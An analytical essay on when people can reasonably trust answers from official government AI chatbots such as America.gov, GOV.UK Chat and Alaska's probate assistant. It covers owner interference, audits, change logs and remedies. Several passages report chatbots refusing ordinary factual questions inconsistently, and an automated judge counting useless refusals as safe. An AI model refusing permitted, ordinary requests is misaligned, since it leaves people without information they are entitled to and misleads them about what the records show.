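On Tuesday morning, America.gov's answer on grocery prices seems to have depended on the facts. Government statisticians collect prices, the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes them, and the chatbot found the figures and restated them. If prices had fallen sharply, the figures and the answer would presumably have been different. But people who answer to the President can alter the chatbot, and the President has a strong interest in what it tells voters about grocery prices.

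A source can still be useful when someone has the power to alter it, as an editor does with any newspaper. If nobody uses that power, the answer still depends on the prices, and a user who believes it may well know that it is true. But what she is entitled to believe depends on how likely interference is, given the evidence she has, and it is hard for her to rule out interference that leaves no trace.

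Suppose that a chatbot left to itself answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time. Its owner would like the answer to a certain question to be yes, and *c* is the chance that the owner changes a no into a yes. If the true answer is yes, users see a yes with probability 0.9 + 0.1*c*. If the true answer is no, they see a yes with probability 0.1 + 0.9*c*. For someone who began undecided, the probability that a yes is correct is therefore

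(0.9 + 0.1*c*) / (1 + *c*).

With no interference, this probability is 90%. It falls to about 83% if *c* is one in ten and to about 63% if *c* is one half. If the owner always interferes, it is 50%, which is where the user started. A modest suspicion of interference therefore makes the answer considerably less useful, even if the suspicion is mistaken.

Any "no" that reaches the user is still right 90% of the time, because interference removes true and false noes in the same proportion. This is why historians and courts give extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. It is also the best reason to believe the first answers on America.gov. In its initial analyses, the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, found that the chatbot generally gave evidence-based answers backed by government records, even where those records contradicted the administration,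 so the people who built the site were allowing such answers at the time.

An answer that contradicts the chatbot's owner can still be inaccurate. At the launch, Trump claimed to be the first president to give up his salary, and the chatbot listed George Washington among earlier presidents who had refused theirs. Washington offered to serve without pay, but he accepted the salary Congress voted him.

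The published exchanges also show that the chatbot went from answering that Biden had won to refusing the question. It did not begin to agree with Trump in any of these reports. Someone who got a substantive answer on either day had little reason to think that anyone had reversed it.

The government has no obvious reason to want wrong answers to most of the questions people will ask, such as what size a passport photo should be. But a government that wants to spend less on a benefit would save money if eligible people came away thinking they did not qualify, and hardly any of them would discover the mistake. Users therefore cannot tell which questions are safe by whether they sound political. There is no evidence that anyone has altered America.gov's answers to save money in this way.

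Health is a harder case because an official with a stake in the answers can change them without touching the chatbot. On the day of the launch, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told a conference that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Céline Gounder, a doctor and medical correspondent for CBS News, points out in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that the site's health answers cite agencies Kennedy runs. In November 2025 one of them, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), rewrote its page on autism and vaccines. The agency had told readers that vaccines do not cause autism, but in the new text it described that claim as not based on evidence, although large studies have repeatedly found no link. If a chatbot restates the page faithfully, its answer will change when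 the page does.

A patient who asks America.gov for a second opinion may get an answer that contradicts their doctor. The chatbot has much less room to contradict Health Secretary Kennedy, so if a patient hears a claim from him and then finds it on America.gov, both may come from the same source.

### "If that were true, I would have heard it"

People also learn from what they are not told. If a neighbour claims that the mayor resigned last week, someone who reads the local paper every morning can reasonably reply that she would have heard. Sanford Goldberg analyses this reasoning in *If That Were True I Would Have Heard about It by Now* (2011). On his account, it is sound only if some source covers such matters, would reliably discover and report the event, has had time to do so, and the hearer would have come across the report. She therefore relies on the source's *coverage*, meaning how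 completely it reports what happens in its field, as well as its accuracy. She could not reason this way if her newspaper were accurate but left out half the news.

Users of an official chatbot probably often take its silence about a problem as evidence that there isn't one. Suppose a man asks America.gov how to store his blood pressure tablets. The answer covers temperature and damp, and he concludes that the tablets haven't been recalled, because a government site would surely have mentioned it. If one such drug in 50 is under recall and the chatbot would mention a recall 95% of the time, its silence lowers the chance that his tablets are affected to about one in 1,000. If it would mention a recall only half the time, the chance is still about one in 100. He would see the same answer in either case, so he needs some idea of how often the chatbot omits such warnings.

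Users can still reason this way if a portal explains its refusals. It could carry a notice that it does not discuss elections, candidates or criminal cases against politicians. Users would then infer nothing from its silence on those subjects and would know to look elsewhere, but its silence about recalls would be as informative as before.

There is a good case for such a policy. Civil servants at a benefits office do not tell visitors what they think of the President, and people of every party need to use the office without feeling that it is against them. Many of the reporters' questions had little to do with passports or pensions. A chatbot that repeatedly contradicts the President may also lose his supporters, who also need information about Medicare. On this view, the mistake was launching without the limits, and adding them within hours was a sensible correction.

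But the chatbot's refusals did not match the stated reason. It told Lotz that it answered questions about "official information" but not election results, although the National Archives publishes the electoral votes. On Tuesday it refused Legum's question about grocery prices, and on Wednesday it answered Agence France-Presse's very similar question about inflation. A ban on political subjects doesn't explain that difference, and neither does a simple plan to hide whatever embarrasses the President, since the inflation answer embarrassed him.

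An unexplained refusal carries no information about the answer if the chatbot refuses every question on the subject, but it is a strong hint that the records are awkward for the government if the chatbot refuses only when they are. Take again a chatbot that is right 90% of the time and a claim that the government would like people to believe. A user who begins undecided and is 90% confident that refusals follow an even-handed rule should raise the probability that the claim is false from 50% to about 52% after a refusal. Another undecided user, who is 90% confident that refusals hide awkward answers, should raise it to about 83%. Both users reason correctly, but they reach different conclusions because they already trusted the government to different degrees, and the one who happened to guess the policy ends up better informed about what the refusal means.

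Someone could tell the two policies apart fairly easily by asking, within the same few minutes, whether Donald Trump was impeached and whether Bill Clinton was. An even-handed rule would produce two refusals or two answers. One pair of questions would prove little because the responses varied so much from user to user, but a few hundred pairs would be good evidence.

A filter for political questions is unlikely to remove drug recalls, so the man with the tablets probably needn't worry about those. He should be less confident about vaccines, because official advice on them has become a political subject. He can also no longer be sure that the chatbot still covers what it covered the day before. For a few hours it stopped giving out ordinary price statistics, and nothing on the site warned users beforehand.

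### A record earned by an earlier version

Gounder asked the chatbot 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other health topics, and found that it got some right and some wrong. Even a perfect score on 37 randomly chosen questions would show only that the true accuracy was probably above 90%. She also chose subjects on which people often hold false beliefs, so her results are better evidence about difficult health questions than about the site as a whole.

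Gounder published her results at 1:33 on Wednesday afternoon, about a day after the launch, so her test took place in the same period when reporters were getting answers, then refusals, then answers again on other subjects. Nothing suggests that the health answers she received changed too. But someone who reads her article in December needs to know whether the chatbot she tested is still the one on the site.

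The site has kept the same name and address, and the same agency runs it, which is enough to settle who is responsible. If the chatbot misleads someone in December, the GSA cannot excuse itself by saying that a different model gave the answers in September. But accuracy depends on the models, their instructions, the filters, the search and the source pages, and the GSA can replace any of these without changing what users see. Similarly, a newspaper's new owner takes over its debts, but if most of the reporters leave, the paper's past accuracy gives readers less reason to trust the next edition.

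A chatbot's track record still counts after an update if the parts that produced its good answers are still in place. If the GSA only added a filter for political questions, the same system would still answer passport questions, and its record on them would still count. Replacing the main language model, however, could affect every answer. A user who is told only that the site "will continue to be updated" cannot tell which kind of change was made.

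On Wednesday morning, two Axios journalists asked the chatbot about the same election, and one got an answer while the other got a refusal, so there was arguably no single version to judge. Stored answers make checking even harder, because someone who asks again within two hours may get a copy of the first reply.

Changing a chatbot often helps its users. GOV.UK Chat became more accurate because its developers kept changing it, and a chatbot that nobody could change would keep repeating its mistakes. Official web pages also change, sometimes without notice and sometimes for the worse, as the CDC's page on vaccines did. The White House could fairly ask why anyone should hold its chatbot to a higher standard than its website.

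Outsiders can compare two versions of a web page. Every visitor to the CDC's page saw the same text, and public archives keep old copies of such pages, so journalists could compare the new wording with the old and ask the agency to defend it. A chatbot writes a separate reply to each question, and most of those replies appear on only one screen. According to Bureaucracy Times, America.gov's stated privacy policy is that the site saves no conversations. That protects people who ask about an illness or their immigration status. But if the site follows that policy, officials cannot look up the answers a particular person received, and auditors cannot grade a random sample of past answers to real users, as they could with recorded phone calls in Canada.

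A public log of changes would partly solve this problem without storing anyone's questions. There was no such log for America.gov, so people outside the government learned that it had changed from reporters who had asked it the same questions repeatedly and kept screenshots. The reporters did this for the 2020 election because the answer was newsworthy. Few people would do it for the rules on survivors' benefits, and a widow who asks about them once has no earlier answer to compare with hers.

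## What has to stand behind an official AI answer before trust is reasonable

A widow who asks America.gov once about survivors' benefits cannot test the chatbot. If it is reasonable for her to trust the answer, the reason must lie largely in how the government runs the channel. An *accountability structure* is the set of named owners, tests, records, audits, corrections and remedies behind a channel's answers. The claim that a good structure makes the answers more believable needs an argument. Air Canada had to pay Jake Moffatt over its chatbot's false statement about refunds, for example, but the payment did not make the statement true.

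### Whether accountability is a reason to believe

When an official AI channel compensates users for its mistakes, they have more reason to act on its answers but no more reason to believe them. A money-back guarantee makes a hair tonic a safer purchase, but it is weak evidence that the tonic works. Even a shop that pays every claim promptly can profit from a useless tonic if most buyers don't bother to claim. Likewise, if two AI channels are each right 90% of the time and only one compensates users for mistakes, their answers are equally likely to be true.

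An institution that expects to pay for its errors has a financial reason to prevent them, but the strength of that reason depends on how many of the people it misleads claim compensation. Suppose a channel gives a million answers a year, one in ten is wrong, and each wrong answer costs the user $500. Better testing would cost $2 million and halve the errors, saving users $25 million. An institution that compensated everyone it misled would pay for the testing. If only one in a thousand of them claimed, the testing would save the institution just $25,000, and it would have no financial reason to do it. The testing would pay for itself only if at least 8% claimed.

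With many official answers, far fewer people would claim compensation for a mistake. Moffatt discovered the mistake because the airline refused him a refund, but a parent who wrongly concludes that she cannot get free childcare may never discover hers. Remedies therefore put the least pressure on institutions to prevent the errors that users are least likely to notice. Audits help because they find errors that users miss. Government departments may also respond more to a bad audit than to a compensation bill, since taxpayers fund the bill. Sanctions can therefore give people a reason to believe an answer only if someone is looking for mistakes.

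The philosopher Katherine Hawley argued in her 2014 article *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* that trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to keep it. Immanuel Kant's neighbours are supposed to have set their clocks by his daily walk. They relied on him, but he had never undertaken to be punctual, so he would not have let them down by staying in bed. A government office that publishes its opening hours does let people down if it is closed during them. Hawley allows that commitments can come with a role, without an explicit promise. A tax agency that invites questions about tax is therefore probably committed to answering them accurately, whatever is in its small print, and a user it misleads has grounds for complaint.

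This is close to the assurance view and has the same weakness, since an institution can sincerely commit itself to accuracy and still be bad at it. Hawley partly addresses this in *How to Be Trustworthy* (2019), arguing that being trustworthy also means avoiding commitments one cannot keep. If an institution is careful in this way, its willingness to stand behind an answer is evidence that it had good grounds for it. If it is careless, its commitment is about as good evidence as the guarantee on the tonic. The user then needs to know whether the institution is careful, and the evidence for that comes mostly from its tests and audits. As a reason for belief, then, commitment seems to depend on the same checking as sanctions do. Unlike accuracy figures, though, it helps explain what the institution owes to a person it has misled.

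The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that checking can also do harm. In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, she complained that governments set British public bodies targets that were chosen for being easy to measure, and that these targets distracted professionals from their real work. The Canadian tax agency's phone lines are a good example, since agents' performance scores depended far more on speed and keeping to schedule than on accuracy. O'Neill wanted people to trust institutions only when they are trustworthy. To help them do so, she recommended *intelligent accountability*, in which an institution explains its work to independent people who have the time and experience to judge it. By that standard, a few hundred answers marked by outside tax specialists are better evidence of trustworthiness than satisfaction scores, however many there are.

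### Eight requirements and the failures behind them

A named owner prevents an institution from disowning what its chatbot says, as Air Canada tried to do. Naming the institution is easier than naming someone who can correct a particular answer. When GOV.UK Chat wrongly said that giving a house to a sister would incur no capital gains tax, the tax office was responsible for the rule and the Government Digital Service for the search and the model. A useful owner has to work out who should fix such an error, so that the user doesn't have to.

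An official channel needs to publish its accuracy for each topic separately because an average can hide a weak area. Suppose 80% of a channel's questions are simple ones about fees and deadlines, which it answers correctly 96% of the time, and the rest are about eligibility, which it answers correctly 66% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 90%. A parent asking whether she qualifies for a benefit needs the 66% figure, and the published average would badly mislead her.

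Independent audits are necessary because institutions tend to grade their own work generously, as auditors found in New York and Canada. The auditor also needs to choose the questions, because an institution that picks them can honestly get a high score and still learn little about what the public asks.

A record of the answer helps settle disputes about what the channel told the user. Moffatt won with a screenshot, but most people don't take one. Storing every conversation creates a privacy risk, so a site could instead give each user a dated copy with a digital signature and then delete its own copy. The signature is a code that proves the agency issued the text. This would protect the user in a dispute, but auditors would have no stored conversations to sample, so they would need volunteers or test questions.

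People can use a public log of changes to tell whether an old audit still applies. The log should give the date and kind of each change, such as a new language model, a new filter or different instructions. An institution may reasonably object that publishing a filter's exact wording would help people get round it, but it could still announce, for example, that the chatbot had stopped answering questions about elections.

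Notifying people who received a wrong answer deals with errors that nobody would otherwise report. Carmakers write to owners when they find a faulty part, without waiting for each driver to have an accident. Official channels seem to do the same only seldom. In one of the Canadian phone calls, an evaluator noticed a wrong answer and nobody told the caller. A channel with signed-in users could search its stored answers for the same mistake and send a correction. If users are anonymous, the best it can do is publish a corrections page, which few of the people it misled will read.

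Someone with an unusual case needs a person who can bind the institution. Double-checking with an official, as people are usually advised to do, is not enough, because the official's answer may be no more binding than the chatbot's and may well be wrong, as auditors found in both Canada and the United States. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) offers private letter rulings, which it will normally honour if the taxpayer has described her facts fully, but the fee and the wait make them useless for ordinary questions. An agency could more cheaply promise not to penalise anyone who followed a written answer from its staff.

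A remedy keeps someone who did nothing wrong from bearing the whole loss. Under *Richmond*, American agencies have less freedom than airlines to provide one, but they can sometimes waive a penalty or, where Congress allows it, accept a late claim.

Only some of these requirements help show whether an answer is likely to be true. Topic figures and audits are the most direct evidence, and a log shows whether that evidence is still current. The record, the official with power to decide and the remedy mainly help after something has gone wrong, and they would be worth having for fairness even if they never made a chatbot more accurate.

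### The six channels compared

The table compares the six channels as the published accounts describe them. The entry on records for GOV.UK Chat comes from the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*, which says that the app groups signed-in users' questions into a conversation history. "Unknown" means those accounts do not settle the point.

| Requirement | Air Canada | MyCity | IRS tax assistant | Canada Revenue Agency chatbot | GOV.UK Chat | America.gov |
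|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but departments own the pages | Yes |
| Accuracy by topic | Unknown | Overall figure only, disputed | Unknown | Overall figure only, from pre-release tests | Overall figure only | Unknown |
| Independent audit | Unknown | Yes, two years after launch | Academic study, no accuracy score | Old version only, six questions | Minister cites an evaluation, results unknown | Unknown, apart from press tests |
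| Record of the answer | Customer's screenshot | City kept records | User has to save it | Agency has transcripts | Yes, for signed-in users | None, by stated policy |
| Log of changes | Unknown | Unknown | No public archive | Unknown | Some changes, in blog posts | None |
| Notice of wrong answers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Impossible if the site saves nothing |
| Human who can bind | Yes, airline staff | Unknown | Only by formal ruling | Only by formal ruling | Departments, not the Chat team | Unknown |
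| Remedy | Yes, after a tribunal ruling | Unknown | Possible relief from penalties | Possible relief from penalties and interest | Unlikely | Unlikely for benefits |

Air Canada's customers have the best remedy but the least evidence about accuracy, while the governments that have published most about accuracy mostly offer weaker remedies. This makes some sense, because a company that could be held liable has little reason to publish its error rate, and a government department that is rarely held liable for its mistakes risks less by disclosing them. None of the six offers both a strong remedy and good evidence about accuracy, which would serve users best.

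Some entries may be unknown only because the institution keeps its results private, as an airline might after testing its chatbot thoroughly. But an institution with good results by topic has an obvious reason to publish them. If it runs a large public channel for a long time without doing so, that is mild evidence that it has no such results or finds them disappointing.

### What the rules demanded in late 2026

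The American guidance closest to the eight requirements is not binding. It comes from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent federal agency that recommends improvements in how other agencies work. Blank and Osofsky did part of their research on automated guidance for ACUS. *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (Recommendation 2022-3, 2022) advises agencies to let users obtain a record of the conversation with the date and time, to keep a searchable public archive that explains each update, and to let users reach a human representative when the tool cannot answer their question. It also advises any agency that thinks it can depart from the tool's answers to state this prominently, including on the user's record.

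The Recommendation also covers cases like that of the car salesman who asked the IRS's assistant about his MBA. Where the law is unsettled or depends heavily on the facts, ACUS wants the agency to be open about the limits of its advice. ACUS asks agencies only to consider whether good-faith reliance should be a defence against penalties. It recommends that both insiders and outside researchers evaluate the systems. It does not recommend publishing accuracy figures, and it does not mention notifying people who received a wrong answer.

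*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB) known as M-25-21, binds federal agencies. For "high-impact" AI, agencies must test the system before release, assess its likely effects, monitor it for changes afterwards, and give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named individual must sign to accept the risk. Agencies had until April 2026 to document all this, and must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver. Limited pilots are exempt.

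A chatbot that only answers questions may not count as high-impact. OMB defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal or otherwise significant effect, and the memo's notes suggest that this means decisions by an agency. If America.gov wrongly tells the widow that she doesn't qualify and she never applies, no agency has decided anything. That may change in 2027, when people are supposed to be able to apply for passports and Medicare through the site, because the memo presumes that AI is high-impact if it controls the ability to apply for critical federal services. This looks like the wrong place to draw the line, because the widow could appeal a letter wrongly refusing her application but has nothing to challenge if a wrong answer keeps her from applying.

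The memo does handle updates sensibly. It defines a significant modification partly as one that makes earlier evaluations misleading, and it requires agencies to plan for reassessment after such a change. But it creates no rights for the public, so a user could not rely on it in court, and the reviewers it requires work for the agency they are reviewing. The White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* presented this in-house review as an advantage, promising that accountability for AI would follow existing processes for government IT and add no new layers of approval.

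According to GovExec (2025), a later OMB memo, M-26-04, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to put accuracy first and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The MyCity chatbot would not have met these requirements, though the memo doesn't cover city chatbots.

Britain relies mainly on publication. Central government departments must publish records of certain algorithmic tools, and the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* encourages other public bodies to do the same. A council chatbot that answers residents' questions could fall within the scheme, according to the *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. In June 2026 a government developers' page, *Document type*, showed a count of 155 such records. The record for GOV.UK Chat describes the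 system's design, which is useful to a specialist, though O'Neill would probably ask who reads it. A specialist can use the record to find weak points in the design, but finding out how often the answers are wrong requires testing.

The European Union's AI Act requires a different kind of openness. The duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the context (Lexology, *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*). Providers must also mark generated text, images and sound so that software can detect them. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to add these marks, but the chatbot notice had no such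 delay, according to Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy*. The Act's stricter rules for high-risk AI will mostly arrive in December 2027, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me*.

None of the six channels belongs to an EU institution, but the German beauty company whose chatbot invented specialist titles would come under Article 50 today and would have to tell customers that they were talking to an AI system. That disclosure might make some customers more careful, but they would not learn from it that the doctors had no specialist training.

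### Alaska's delayed probate assistant

Alaska's courts tested their chatbot for much longer than planned, though none of these rules required it. The Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) answers questions about probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026) reports that the project was meant to take three months but had taken more than fifteen by the start of the year. Stacey Marz, who runs the court system's administration, said the usual practice of releasing a basic version and improving it later was wrong for this tool, because people who acted on a false or incomplete answer could suffer real harm.

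The team had instructed AVA to use only the court's material, but it still made things up. When asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, but Alaska has no law school. Staff tested it with 91 questions, including one about the form for transferring a dead relative's car. Checking the answers took staff so much work that they cut the list to 16 questions, or 15 according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers. The shorter list included questions that AVA had got wrong, complicated questions and questions that people were likely to ask often.

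Sixteen questions are too few to measure accuracy well. If they were a random sample and AVA answered every one correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 17%. With 91 correct answers out of 91, it could be as high as about 3%. But AVA's questions were not a random sample, and its developer had used the results of the longer test to improve the answers. A system can improve on a particular test without getting much better at anything else, and OMB advises agencies to guard against this when they buy AI.

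The short list is better suited to detecting changes. The companies that supply the underlying models regularly replace them, and an old mistake can come back with a new model. Running the same 16 questions after every update is an easy way to check for this. A court that also wanted an accuracy figure would need a sample of questions each time that AVA had never been given.

AVA finally went live in January 2026. Its designers had hoped it could do the work of the court's human helpers, but Marz told NBC News that they were not confident enough in its accuracy or completeness. The courts showed the kind of restraint Hawley has in mind by committing only to general information about one subject in one state, because they doubted they could keep a larger commitment.

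The long delay before the assistant's release does not prove that the released version is reliable. The Alaska Court System's question-and-answer page for users, *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, still warns of mistakes, tells people to check the linked pages, and gives no accuracy figure. It also says that the court keeps transcripts and may ask outside organisations to audit the answers and publish a report. Such a report would give a grieving user much better evidence of reliability than the delay does.

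### A framework that starts from the user

The eight requirements mostly concern what an institution does out of the user's sight. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, instead ask when a particular user has adequate grounds to rely on a particular answer. They presuppose accuracy and add three conditions. The system must show the limits of its competence in a way the user can act on (*epistemic humility*). The user must be able in practice to inspect the basis of the answer and challenge it (*epistemic access*). The system must also resist *epistemic injustice*, meaning that it must not discount people's knowledge, or their need for guidance, because of who they are.

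On their account, a high score on one condition cannot make up for failure on another. This is persuasive, because an answer with excellent links is still dangerous if it sounds so certain about an unsettled point of law that the user has no reason to open the links. They also require a system to maintain its warnings when the user asks for confirmation. MyCity's chatbot failed this requirement when a reporter asked and it contradicted the disclaimer on its own page.

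Karnatak and colleagues give good evidence that citations are not enough. They cite a test in which three AI legal research tools gave fabricated or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries. Sometimes the cited case was real but did not support the claim, a mistake that takes a lawyer some work to find. They also describe a medical benchmark in which models gave fuller help to a physician than to a patient with the same problem. An automated judge found no harm in 73% of the unhelpful responses that a physician had rated as harmful. Institutions that use language models to grade their own chatbots may therefore count useless refusals as safe.

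The framework's condition of access is difficult to apply to the public because the framework is mainly for professionals, who can often assess a source if the system shows it to them. The parent asking about childcare has the links but cannot tell whether a missing regulation changes the answer. If users must be able to verify answers themselves, hardly anyone who needs an official channel could reasonably rely on one. Hardwig's defence of relying on experts counts against so strict a condition.

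If a company cannot reveal how its system works, Karnatak and colleagues would accept other safeguards instead, including audits and ways to contest an answer. The same exception seems right when users lack the expertise to check an answer themselves. Someone must be able to inspect the basis of the answers, but it need not be the user. Users should still be able to challenge an answer, because they may know facts about their own case that no auditor does.

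### Relying on watchdogs that users never consult

Backing an official answer with audits, logs and testing may seem only to move the problem. A parent reading the answer on her phone cannot see these any more than she can see the regulations, and if she looked up the audit, she would have to take the auditor's word. O'Neill makes a similar point about accountability in general. Checking a doctor's work means trusting the people who check it, so some trust always remains.

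People often reasonably depend on checks they have never seen. A lift passenger has not met the inspector or read the report, but her trust is well placed if inspectors really do examine the lift, would find a dangerous fault and could have the lift closed. Her part is to notice whether there is a sign on the door. Lackey divides the work between hearer and source similarly. A reductionist would want the passenger to have some reason to think that inspections happen. She usually has one, because she has seen lifts out of service and knows that accidents make the news.

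Moving trust from the channel to a watchdog can also make that trust better founded. The parent cannot judge the answer about childcare, but she may be able to judge whether the body that tested the channel is independent and has a reason to find faults. A newspaper gains from exposing a bad government chatbot, while the department that runs it does not. One good test serves every user, so a few specialists can do checks that would be impractical for users to do individually.

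A watchdog that users have never heard of can therefore make answers more accurate. But its silence should reassure them only if its warnings would reach them. Suppose that one official channel in five is seriously unreliable, and that a watchdog would discover this 90% of the time. If every warning reached a user, hearing nothing would lower the chance that her channel is seriously unreliable from 20% to about 2%. If one warning in five reached her, hearing nothing would lower it only to about 17%.

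Trust of this kind fails when auditors depend on the body they are auditing, as when American tax auditors graded IRS staff's answers against those of the agency's own assistant. It also fails when nobody acts on the findings, as in New York, where the technology office rejected all the Comptroller's recommendations. Findings can also soon be out of date, as in Canada, where the audit tested a chatbot that the agency replaced within weeks.

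Some subjects, such as survivors' benefits, may have no watchdog, and each user may assume that someone else is checking the answers. Very few people rated the MyCity chatbot's answers, so anyone who trusted it because many others used it would have been relying on checks that hardly anyone made.

An official channel could show beside each answer when an outside body last tested the system on that topic, the system's score, and whether the system has changed since. Lifts often carry a similar certificate with the date of the last inspection.
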